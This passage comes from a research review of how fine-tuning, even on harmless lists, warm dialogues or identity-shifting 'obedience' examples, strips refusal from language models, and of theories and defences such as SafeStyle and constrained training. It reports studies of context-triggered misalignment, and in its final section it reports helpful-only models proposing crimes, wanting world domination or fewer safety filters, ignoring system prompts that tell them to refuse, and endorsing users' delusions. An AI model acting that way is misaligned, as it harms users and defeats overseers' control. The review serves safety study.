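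Models also lost some refusal on requests that did not match their training style. Copies trained on lists had the largest overall increase in attack success rate, including on other styles, while those trained on a natural mixture of styles had the smallest. In a later run with 10,000 news-style tasks, Llama's attack success rate rose by 34 percentage points on news-style requests but by less than one point on the original wording. After 10,000 legal-style tasks, it rose by 57 points on legal-style requests and by 52 on the original wording. Matching styles can therefore explain almost all of the loss of refusal after news-style training, but very little of it after legal-style training.

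The team also tested whether the model was reacting to particular words. They trained it on list requests that all began the same way, then gave it harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The attack success rate still rose significantly. It rose much less when the harmful request shared an opening word with the training data but did not ask for a list. The model had evidently learned something about list requests in general, so a filter that only detects repeated phrases in fine-tuning data could miss the problem.

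### Lists and mathematics in ordinary data

The first sign that lists were risky came from *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), in which He, Xia and Henderson searched Alpaca for harmless examples that resembled openly harmful data in their effect on the model or in its internal activity. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 examples with the most similar activity, its attack success rate rose from 0% to 71%. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples produced a rate of 13%, and 100 openly harmful examples produced 66%.

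All the top examples in that selection were lists. Other selections contained many mathematics questions and unit conversions, so He and colleagues tested both formats directly.

| 100 examples used for fine-tuning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| Random Alpaca examples, answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Alpaca examples that ask for lists | 39.4% |
| Alpaca examples that involve mathematics | 56.3% |
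| School mathematics problems from another dataset | 41.0% |

The tasks in the second row were the same as in the first, and only the form of the answers changed, yet the attack success rate more than quadrupled. Answer format can therefore cause a loss of refusal by itself.

He and colleagues suggest that list data moves the start of an answer from an apology to something like a first step. This agrees with the large boost to "1" that Leong and colleagues measured in the same model. It would also explain why list training spreads to other styles. Many harmful requests ask how to do something, and a numbered list is a natural way to answer them, so a model that has learned to start with "1" would be more likely to comply.

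But the rewriting also gave many of the answers the same opening, because the team sometimes just put "1." in front of them. The identity-shifting examples all open with the same phrase too, and repeating any fixed opening might have had a similar effect. Rewriting the answers to share some other first word would have helped show whether the layout or the shared opening was responsible.

Format also cannot fully explain why some training data leads to more harmful answers. Fine-tuning on the 100 school mathematics problems that least resembled harmful data produced an attack success rate of 19%, compared with 53% for the 100 that resembled it most. The examples were all in the same general format, and the two models scored within two points of each other on mathematics. A company that wants to fine-tune a model on mathematics can therefore drop the riskier problems with little loss in mathematics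 performance.

### Prompt templates and refusals in a matching style

The form of a request also includes the text around it. Most chat models receive requests inside a template, often with a system prompt in front, and fine-tuning data usually repeats one template. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu et al., 2024) proposes that developers leave the safety prompt out of the training data and add it only when the model is in use, so that the model receives harmful requests in a different context from the one in which it learned its new behaviour.

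The idea fits the earlier finding that an obedient GPT-3.5 Turbo regained most of its refusals under an ordinary system prompt, but it is less reliable as a general defence. When Xiao and colleagues tested Lyu's method on three models, it helped Llama and Gemma much more than Qwen. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised Qwen's attack success rate by 38 percentage points with the safety prompt and by 30 without any defence.

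Xiao and colleagues proposed a different remedy, SafeStyle, which adds 50 refusals to the fine-tuning data and rewrites the refused requests in the style of that data. If the training tasks ask for poems, for example, the harmful requests the model learns to refuse also ask for poems. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on requests in the training style after it trained on 10,000 tasks in that style. A negative figure means the model became safer than it was before fine-tuning.

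| Training style | No defence | Safety prompt in use only | Ordinary refusals added | Matching refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | +2.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +11.2 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +17.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +31.0 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −26.8 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −4.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

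Matching refusals worked best for every style in this model. They also worked best in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and training data tested overall. The exception was Gemma trained on code-style tasks, where the safety prompt did slightly better. Models trained with matching refusals still learned the intended style about as well as they did with other defences.

Matching refusals had a much smaller advantage over ordinary ones on real instruction data, which already mixes many styles. Training Llama on Dolly raised its attack success rate by 41.6 points without either kind of refusal, but lowered it by 3.7 points with ordinary refusals and by 4.5 with matching ones. Matching therefore seems most worthwhile when a company trains a model on a narrow kind of document, such as contracts. Xiao and colleagues did not test the method on obedience data, where matching refusals would need to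 include the role and fixed opening phrase that the data repeats.

### Bad behaviour that appears only in familiar contexts

Mixing ordinary data into the training set can tie a model's behaviour more strongly to context. Dubiński and colleagues showed this for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour. They used openly bad training data and measured answers to open-ended questions, not refusal, so their results apply to refusal after fine-tuning only by analogy.

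In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the total, all contained poisonous ingredients, and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. When the researchers changed the questions to mention the sea or fishing, it sometimes gave misaligned answers that had nothing to do with recipes. For example, it did so 8.7% of the time on a question about being bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time on one about making money quickly in the maritime industry.

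In a second experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and code containing hidden security flaws. They then asked the usual questions with and without a system prompt telling the model to format its answer like code. With 20% flawed code in the mix, the model gave misaligned answers 22% of the time with the code-style prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without it. The rate without the prompt stayed below 0.4% even with 90% flawed code, so anyone testing only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that adding a little helpful data had solved the problem.

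Training on good data afterwards worked better. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the share of misaligned answers under the code-style prompt fell to 0.41%. That is small, but still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

The features that bring out such behaviour can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that it will not show the behaviour unasked. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to take on Hitler's identity, using a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so almost every time with the training prompt. Some also did so when a prompt told them *never* to adopt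 an unexpected character, or just to be funny when role-playing.

These effects varied widely between training runs. For the prompt about being funny, the share of answers claiming to be Hitler ranged from 0% in some models to 90% in others. When the team used a different inoculation prompt, only prompts very close to it had any effect. The results show that these effects can occur but don't measure how often. They also suggest that testing a model trained on obedience data with one ordinary system prompt is not enough, because a customer's own prompt might share a few words or a role-playing format with the training prompt and bring back more of the obedience than the test revealed.

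Models also pick up accidental cues from their developers' data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behaviour in Tulu 3 to particular groups of training examples. The word "elucidate", for instance, appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single programming dataset. Tulu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code, even when they are unrelated to programming.

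Murray and colleagues also tested causation by changing the training data. In about 250 of Tulu 3's training examples, the user asks when a famous person invented something that the person did not invent, and the answer corrects the mistake. The trained model also "corrected" accurate questions of this form, denying, for example, that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing such examples or adding accurate questions with normal answers made the error less common. Like SafeStyle, the second fix gives the model examples in which the same form calls for a different response.

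Refusal can become attached to the wrong cues in the same way. Using an automated search, Murray and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. They could not trace this refusal to the model's training data, which is not public, and their causal tests did not cover refusal.

### Tone and persona in the data

Companies often fine-tune models to sound warmer, particularly for customer service or emotional support. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) cites earlier work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training on warm answers made models less accurate and more inclined to agree with users. Cheung and Yang tested whether warmth also weakens refusal.

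Researchers fine-tuned four small open models on 1,431 conversations from a public collection of empathetic dialogues. The share of harmful requests that each model did not refuse rose from 40% to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 60% to 88% for Mistral-7B and from 37% to 59% for SmolLM3-3B. It fell slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, which had already failed to refuse 94% of the requests before fine-tuning.

These dialogues differ from ordinary data in subject and length as well as tone. For a fairer comparison, Cheung and Yang took one set of public chatbot conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's answers in a warm tone. Fine-tuning on about 3,200 of the rewritten conversations made two of the four models less likely to refuse. In one published answer, the warm tone carried over into harmful content. Asked about torture, the model should have refused, but it named methods while repeatedly assuring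 the user of its support.

The users' tone also mattered. Cheung and Yang made another version of the data in which the users were blunt and sceptical and the assistant stayed warm while calming the conversation. Models trained on this version refused more often than the original models in all four cases, and still sounded warmer. Rewriting only the users' side restored much of the refusal but added little or no warmth. They conclude that warmth is not harmful in itself. In ordinary friendly conversations the assistant is nearly always both warm and compliant, so a model trained on them learns the two together.

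The evidence for this is thin. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the two kinds of warm data was significant for one of four models on direct harmful requests and for two on a set of more elaborate attacks. Cheung and Yang also counted refusals by matching phrases, so a sympathetic reply that contains "I'm sorry" but declines nothing may count as a refusal and make the model look safer than it is. Measurements inside the models do not clearly support their explanation either. If warm training tied warmth to compliance, the directions for the two should have moved closer together, but they moved further apart in all four models after ordinary warm training.

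The identity-shifting examples give the model an extreme version of a persona that always complies. Cheung and Yang's results suggest that a persona does less damage when the training data also includes examples of it holding back, and the identity-shifting data has none. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' finding that harmfulness dropped sharply when they added a few refusals to that data.

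### Whether style is a cause or a marker

Style could cause the loss of refusal, or it could mark examples that are risky for another reason. He and colleagues' results suggest the second, because their search selected examples whose effects resembled those of harmful data, without looking for lists, and still turned up lists. List examples had a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the gradients of harmful examples, while random examples averaged about −0.04. The selected lists also did more damage than lists chosen at random, so something besides the format made them risky.

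Experiments that changed only the style show that style is also a cause of the loss of refusal. The loss changed when Xiao and colleagues rewrote the same tasks in different forms, and when He and colleagues rewrote the same answers as lists. The two possibilities are compatible, because rewriting an answer as a list changes how training on it moves the weights, and may make that movement more like the effect of harmful data. Style would then be one of several features that determine how similarly two examples affect the model.

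*LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Xiao and colleagues apply this idea to refusal. If safety training taught a model to associate certain forms of request with refusal, and later training associates a form such as a list with helpful answers, the form could affect the model's response more than the harmful content does.

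The hypothesis fits An and colleagues' finding that models can follow instructions after training on answers alone, and the first-word measurements, in which one learned opening displaced another. It fits other results less well. Giving Leong and colleagues' obedient model the start of a refusal did not reliably make it complete the refusal, so its training had changed more than the way answers begin. Dubiński and colleagues' models learned narrow bad behaviour in one format and then behaved badly in many other ways whenever that format returned. The models in both studies learned more than style, even where style determined whether the behaviour appeared.

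SafeStyle tests how much style itself matters. Its refusal examples cover the same harmful aims as ordinary ones and differ only in the style of the request, so if style were just a marker, rewriting the requests should have made no difference. For Llama trained on poems or legal documents, the rewriting turned a rise in the attack success rate into a fall. For lists it made little difference, because ordinary refusals had already prevented the loss of safety.

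## Theories of why so few examples are enough

Safety training can use more than 100,000 examples, yet ten obedience examples can undo most of its effect. One general explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment changes how a model answers more than what it knows. The hypothesis does not specify which part of the answer, or of the model, changes so easily. Researchers have proposed four more specific explanations, which locate the weakness in the first few words of an answer, the link between a model's knowledge and its task, the geometry of its weights, or the character it plays. These explanations could overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

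### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They noticed that refusals nearly always start the same way. For example, Llama-2-7b-Chat opened 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Even a base model becomes much safer when someone starts its answers with a refusal phrase. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests on its own, but to between 2% and 16% with these openings. It has evidently learned from pretraining that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can succeed by changing only the opening of an answer.

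To find out whether it does, the team gave the safety-aligned and base versions of a model the same request *u* and the same harmful answer *a*. At each position *k*, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions' predictions of the next token:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid u, a_{<k}) \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid u, a_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid u, a_{<k})}$$

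The sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *D*<sub>k</sub> is 0 when the predictions are identical. In both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later. A few words into a harmful answer, the safety-aligned model's predictions for the next word were similar to the base model's.

The chain rule of probability shows why such a small difference can matter so much. The probability of a whole answer is a product, so a very small first factor makes the whole product small:

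$$p(a \mid u) = p(a_1 \mid u)\,\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(a_t \mid u, a_{<t})$$

Suppose a safety-aligned model starts a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and, once it has started, continues harmfully half the time. It then gives a harmful answer 0.05% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the chance of a harmful start to 90%, the total rises to 45%, even though the model is no more likely to continue a harmful answer once it has started one.

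When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples of explicit compliance, the first few tokens had by far the largest gradients, and their probabilities changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 76% after four updates and 88% after six.

Qi's team suggest that safety training stays shallow because its data rarely shows an assistant starting to help with a crime and then refusing. Human writers do not naturally produce such examples. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model writes, so a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for how it would continue a harmful answer.

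Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts its next word confidently, so training has little left to correct. If that word has a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the model's predictions is smaller than *C*√(2ε), where *C* limits how strongly the weights affect the word scores. But the probabilities they measured late in the answers were only around 0.5, where the bound is too loose to show that the gradient is small. Confidence did rise sharply after the first few words, which supports the general trend. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow alignment to weak training signals later in the answer.

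### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

If the theory is right, keeping the first few tokens close to their original probabilities should preserve refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by replacing the usual fine-tuning objective with one that minimises, on average over the examples,

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(a_t \mid u, a_{<t})}{p_{\text{aligned}}(a_t \mid u, a_{<t})}\right)$$

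Here σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β<sub>t</sub> sets how strongly the objective keeps token *t*'s probability near its original value. The gradient for each token is the ordinary gradient multiplied by 2/(1 + *r*<sup>β<sub>t</sub></sup>), where *r* is the token's probability divided by its original probability. When a token is ten times as likely as it was originally, this multiplier is about 0.02 for β<sub>t</sub> = 2 and 0.89 for β<sub>t</sub> = 0.1. The team set β<sub>t</sub> to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the first five tokens could change little while later tokens trained almost normally.

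The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning. Before it, they were 0% on the identity-shifting test and below 2% on the others.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 explicit-compliance examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
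| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The constraint prevented most of the loss, even with obedience data. Both models still improved at the harmless tasks, so it did not simply stop them from learning, though Llama's mathematics accuracy reached only 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Under ordinary training, the identity-shifting examples damaged Llama less than the explicit-compliance data did, but under the constraint they damaged it more. Some of their effect may come from changes later in the answer.

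The team also tried making safety training deeper. They fine-tuned Llama on 256 safety examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. After benign fine-tuning, it also refused harmful requests more often than the original model did, but it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on openly harmful data.

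Other training methods can also extend safety past the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training and measured how much it reduced the log-probability of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. The average reduction was 3.3 for the baseline and 9.0 with the new order, equivalent to making each token about 27 and 8,000 times less likely. Even the baseline had some effect well past the opening. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding whether to answer, and safety training has its greatest effect around that decision.

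Obedience training seems to have changed how Llama-2-7b-Chat continues an answer as well as how it starts one. If the training had changed only the first words, as a purely first-words account implies, the obedient model should have completed a refusal begun for it at least as well as a model with no safety training. Supplying a refusal opening cut the Llama 2 base model's harmful answers by at least three-quarters. Leong and colleagues found that their obedient copy of Llama-2-7b-Chat still gave about half of its unsafe answers, even after much longer openings. The comparison is rough because the tests and judges differed.

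The changes to the output are also weak evidence of what the model represents internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harm become easier to detect as a harmful answer gets longer, at positions where the output has supposedly returned to that of a base model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, states that post-training can change refusal more readily than knowledge, but that the evidence does not establish that it changes only style.

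### Losing the link between knowledge and task

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng and colleagues divide performance into knowledge and task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. They argue that the first steps of new training undo task alignment but leave the knowledge mostly intact. A model that appears to have forgotten how to refuse may therefore have lost only the ability to apply its knowledge by refusing.

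Real models learn overlapping facts at every stage, which makes the two parts hard to separate. The team therefore trained a small model from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To check whether the model still contained the facts, the team retrained copies of it on questions about half of the original people, then tested those copies on the other half. The retraining could restore the model's ability to answer, but it could not supply the facts in the test. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps of training and to 96% in copies from the end.

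The theoretical argument starts with one linear layer that turns inputs *X* into outputs *Y* = *WX*. Fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ*W*, and the argument assumes that *W*<sup>⊤</sup>Δ*W* = 0, so the change is at right angles to everything the layer could already produce. The output then changes by Δ*Y* = Δ*WX*, and

$$Y^\top \Delta Y = X^\top W^\top \Delta W X = 0$$

The old output remains, with a new component added at right angles to it. Later layers may respond differently to the sum, but the original information is still recoverable.

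The full argument stacks *L* such layers, each of which adds its output to its input. It assumes that every weight matrix has a norm (a measure of its size) of at most δ and that every change has a norm of at most ε, with both numbers small. The shift is then nearly at right angles to the main direction of the activations at each layer, and the total shift at the end is at most

$$L\,\varepsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\lVert X^0 \rVert$$

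where *X*<sup>0</sup> is the input to the first layer. Because the shift builds up from layer to layer, Zheng and colleagues reasoned that freezing the lowest layers should reduce it. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the ten identity-shifting examples, the attack success rate was 99.8% with no frozen layers, 79.6% with three and 1.2% with six.

The bound does not explain the striking freezing result. If every layer adds equally to the shift, freezing 6 of 32 layers would reduce the limit by only about a fifth. The attack success rate also can't show whether the partly frozen model learned the obedient role and still refused, or failed to learn the role.

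The assumptions are also hard to meet. Real models contain attention and other nonlinear operations. If *W* is a square matrix of full rank, *W*<sup>⊤</sup>Δ*W* = 0 holds only when Δ*W* is zero, so in most trained layers the condition could hold only approximately. In the experiment with invented people, the first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as the original question training. The changes at right angles to that space came later, after most of the performance had been lost, so the linear argument describes the later training better than the early steps that caused most of the loss.

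The broader theory does not depend on this argument. It predicts that a model that has lost refusal should need far fewer examples to relearn it than a model that never had it would need to learn it. The theory would be wrong if relearning took as many examples as the original training, but ten refusals were enough in the team's own test.

A related theory is that the model stops refusing because it reverts towards its pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes each dataset as pulling on the model in proportion to its size, and pretraining data is vastly larger than safety data. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that narrower fine-tuning data strengthens the reversion, which would fit ten examples that share an opening and a role. But the obedient model finished refusals less reliably than the Llama 2 base model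 did, so it had not just returned to its earlier behaviour.

### Curved paths through the weights

Fine-tuning on harmless data damages refusal, which is surprising because most directions of change in a model's weights seem to have little effect on it. A random update to a model with 3 billion weights would put only about one 30-millionth of its squared length into any chosen set of 100 directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose that training can start in a safe direction and then curve into a dangerous one.

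They measure danger with the Fisher information matrix *F*, which describes how much a model's predictions change when its weights move in each direction. For a small change Δθ, the loss of a skill such as refusal is approximately ½Δθ<sup>⊤</sup>*F*Δθ. Their theory applies when a few directions account for nearly all of this sensitivity, the fine-tuning gradient *g* starts almost at right angles to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them. After a short training time *t*, the weights have moved by approximately

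$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

where *H* contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss and describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first term barely touches the sensitive directions, but *Hg* can point straight into them. Movement along them then grows with *t*², and the damage, which depends on the square of that movement, grows with *t*⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the early damage by 16. Refusal could appear stable for a while and then collapse, and a defence that checked only the starting direction would miss the problem.

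The proof shows that damage follows if these conditions hold, but it doesn't show that real models meet them. Springer and colleagues confirmed that a few directions dominate the sensitivity, but calculating the effect of curvature required too much computation. The main proof also assumes the starting model is perfect at each skill, although they say a weaker assumption would do, and it covers only the early part of training. They call the damage inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

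In their main experiment, they fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, which measures how much of the resulting weight change lay along the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the more damaging datasets mostly had higher scores. One exception was a case that especially needs explaining, the set of 100 harmless Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method selects for their similarity to harmful data. Training on these examples raised the average harmfulness of Llama-3.2-3B from 1.11 to 3.70 out of 5, compared with 1.76 for random examples, but their overlap scores did not clearly stand out from those of benign data.

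The score was also unreliable for LoRA. With LoRA, the same 100 examples raised Llama's harmfulness only to 1.18, and fine-tuning on conversation summaries or school mathematics left it at 1.10. These results conflict with the claim that every kind of fine-tuning erodes safety. The score also cannot show that a path curved, because it uses only the final change. A model that moved straight into the sensitive directions could get the same score. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) takes a more suitable approach by tracking how far the weights drift towards dangerous directions during benign fine-tuning.

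Earlier experiments had cast doubt on the idea of separate safety directions. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of the weight change along those directions. This preserved more of both the gain in mathematics and the harmfulness than keeping the same number of random directions did. When the training data mixed mathematics with 20% harmful examples, removing the safety directions from the weight change reduced both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy.

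Ponkshe's team conclude that these directions matter for learning in general. If so, ordinary fine-tuning could affect them from the first step, and curvature would not be needed to explain the loss of refusal. The result does not refute Springer's theory, because Ponkshe's team define the directions by how far the weights moved during safety training, while the theory defines them by how sensitive the model's predictions are.

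Guo and colleagues used the same kind of sensitivity measure but found a different geometry. They also found that safety depends on few directions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for safety, compared with 27% for science questions. But safety training had made refusal about 100 times less sensitive in most layers, and only the last layers became sensitive again after benign fine-tuning.

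One of Guo's results nevertheless supports the claim that the starting direction is a poor guide. The team used two methods to choose 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted little with safety. For the most heavily safety-trained version of Llama, the examples chosen by one method led to an attack success rate of 71%, compared with 63% for random examples. The geometric theory can explain this result, but so could any other process that spreads damage during training.

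In the theory, the gradient of openly harmful data points into the sensitive directions from the start, so the early damage grows with *t*² instead of *t*⁴. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found this kind of direct interference in Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. It is unclear whether identity-shifting examples, which pair harmless tasks with explicit obedience, behave more like harmful or ordinary data.

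### A change of character

After pretraining, a model can imitate many kinds of people and machines. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Further training on an answer then makes the Assistant more like whoever would have given that answer. A few examples could be enough because the model only has to adopt an obedient character it can already imitate, rather than learn obedience from nothing.

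Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two possibilities, gives a rough idea of the scale. With *m* training examples,

$$\frac{P(\text{obedient} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{usual} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{obedient})}{P(\text{usual})} \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{p(a_i \mid u_i, \text{obedient})}{p(a_i \mid u_i, \text{usual})}$$

A wholly obedient character might be five times as likely as the usual Assistant to give each of ten answers. Together, those answers would multiply the odds in favour of the obedient character by almost ten million. The number is only an illustration, because gradient training does not carry out this calculation.

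Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested a similar idea by training traits directly. They had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance while being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on 6,000 answers for each trait and subject. The models also showed the traits in subjects the training had not covered. Training the evil trait barely changed the models' scores on the MMLU exam, whereas training on incorrect advice lowered them. The team argue that fine-tuning changed a general disposition, not the models' knowledge.

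The researchers describe the sycophantic trait as "excessive compliance", which makes it the closest of the three to obedience. But its training data came from instructions to flatter and agree, not to carry out every order. When the researchers framed harmful requests to suit the trait, the sycophantic Llama model fulfilled 56% and the Qwen model 45%, compared with 0% for the original models. The rates for the evil trait were 76% for Llama and 81% for Qwen.

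A learned character does not necessarily control every answer. The model with the evil trait still did not fulfill some direct harmful requests, and its activity along a direction associated with evil stayed near its usual level in those cases. In the ten-example experiment, by contrast, models fulfilled most direct harmful requests. Su's team used the model most similar to the obedient one rather than obedience data itself, so their results can't establish whether the identity-shifting examples work by selecting a character. They also acknowledge that their internal measurements show correlation, not causation.

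On the persona account, bad behaviour is weaker evidence of the Assistant's usual character when the training prompt openly requests it. This would explain why inoculation prompting works. Marks and colleagues point out that models trained on insecure code do not become broadly misaligned if the training prompts request insecure code. The system prompt in identity-shifting data works similarly, because it assigns the obedient role. Obedience should then weaken without that prompt, as it did in Egler and colleagues' audit of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

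Leong's obedient Llama model was about as harmful without its system prompt as with it. If its training data had included the prompt, this result would count against the prediction. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

### Harmless data and training style

All four theories allow harmless data to remove refusal, but they differ on why it does and on how much the style of the data should matter.

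| Theory | Why harmless data could be enough | Expected effect of style |
|---|---|---|
| First few words | Helpful openings replace refusals | Strong, through the way answers begin |
| Lost task alignment | New training disrupts an old task that has a similar format | Some, when formats are similar |
| Geometry | Harmless training can curve into sensitive directions | Possible, but the theory does not identify risky styles |
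| Character | Harmless answers can still suggest a compliant character | Small, unless the style suggests a character |

The clearest test of the first-words theory against the persona theory is an experiment by He and colleagues, in which rewriting harmless answers as numbered lists made fine-tuning on them far more damaging to refusal. The first-words theory explains this result much better, because numbering an answer changes its opening but gives almost no information about the writer's character.

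The first-words theory has a harder time explaining the effect of request style. Xiao and colleagues found that refusal dropped most when harmful requests asked for the same form of response as the training tasks. A model could learn to use a certain opening only when a request asks for a certain form, but the basic theory does not predict this. Task alignment explains the result naturally if each form counts as a separate task, but it doesn't specify where one task ends and another begins, so it could fit many different results.

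The persona theory has trouble explaining why ordinary instruction data removes refusals. A safety-aligned assistant would have answered Alpaca's harmless questions anyway, so 100 such examples should provide little evidence for a new character. Yet 100 random examples removed most refusals in Guo and colleagues' tests. The geometric theory explains this result more easily because its mechanism does not depend on what the answers suggest about their author.

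The persona theory better explains the results of fine-tuning on identity-shifting data. A character who always obeys would have no reason to finish a refusal that someone else had started, which fits the strongest evidence against a purely first-words account. The two theories are also compatible, since the fixed affirmative phrase could replace the refusal's opening while the role changes what follows. Training separate models on the role without the phrase and on the phrase without the role would show how much each contributes.

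Prefix tuning on the ten identity-shifting examples left Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate at 0%, while prefix tuning on Alpaca raised it. None of the four theories easily explains this difference. The hidden text that prefix tuning learns should be well suited to changing a model's first words or giving it a role.

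## How models built never to refuse behave otherwise

If fine-tuning can make a model's character more obedient, as the persona account holds, it should change more than how the model responds to harmful requests. Helpful-only models are a good place to look for such changes because their builders deliberately remove refusal as completely as they can. Researchers had rarely studied these models' other behaviour before *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (Khursheed, Sosis and colleagues, 2026), which audited five of them and trained several more. Most of the five still complied when a system prompt told them to refuse, and some gave alarming answers to harmless questions.

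### An audit of five helpful-only models

The audit covered Jinx, the version of Qwen3-32B that Zhao and Dong released, and a Qwen3.5 model that had lost its refusals through abliteration. It also covered helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The table shows which models the study names for each of four problems. A dash means the study does not name the model for that problem.

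| Problem | Jinx | Abliterated Qwen3.5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Often extreme | Some | Some, mostly mild | – | – |
| Leftover refusals of harmful requests | – | – | – | Yes | To some extent |
| Regret after complying | Often | – | – | Often | – |
| Agreement with users' delusions | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

The main test of misalignment used eight open questions, on subjects such as being bored or making money quickly. Jinx suggested crimes and dangerous activities, expressed a wish for world domination, and sometimes cited nonexistent system instructions to ignore human laws. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often. It usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions or safety filters so that it could assist users better. Khursheed and colleagues consider this preference a natural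 extension of training against refusal, but dangerous in a highly capable model.

The leftover refusals are a problem for anyone using these models to test dangerous abilities. When the researchers questioned Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 about harmful answers the models had just given, both often disavowed the answers as inappropriate. These statements suggest that the models still classed the answers as wrong, much as Kabir and Tiganj's reinforcement-trained models still rated requests as harmful while fulfilling them. They are poor evidence of anything like remorse.

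Four of the five models supported users who expressed delusions. These users had not asked for anything harmful, so there was nothing to refuse. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the models generalised from never refusing a request to never questioning what a user says.

The team also measured steerability, which is how far a model changes its behaviour to follow its system prompt. They used a system prompt to explicitly instruct the models to refuse harmful requests. Most of the models complied with the requests anyway, although they could follow other system prompts.

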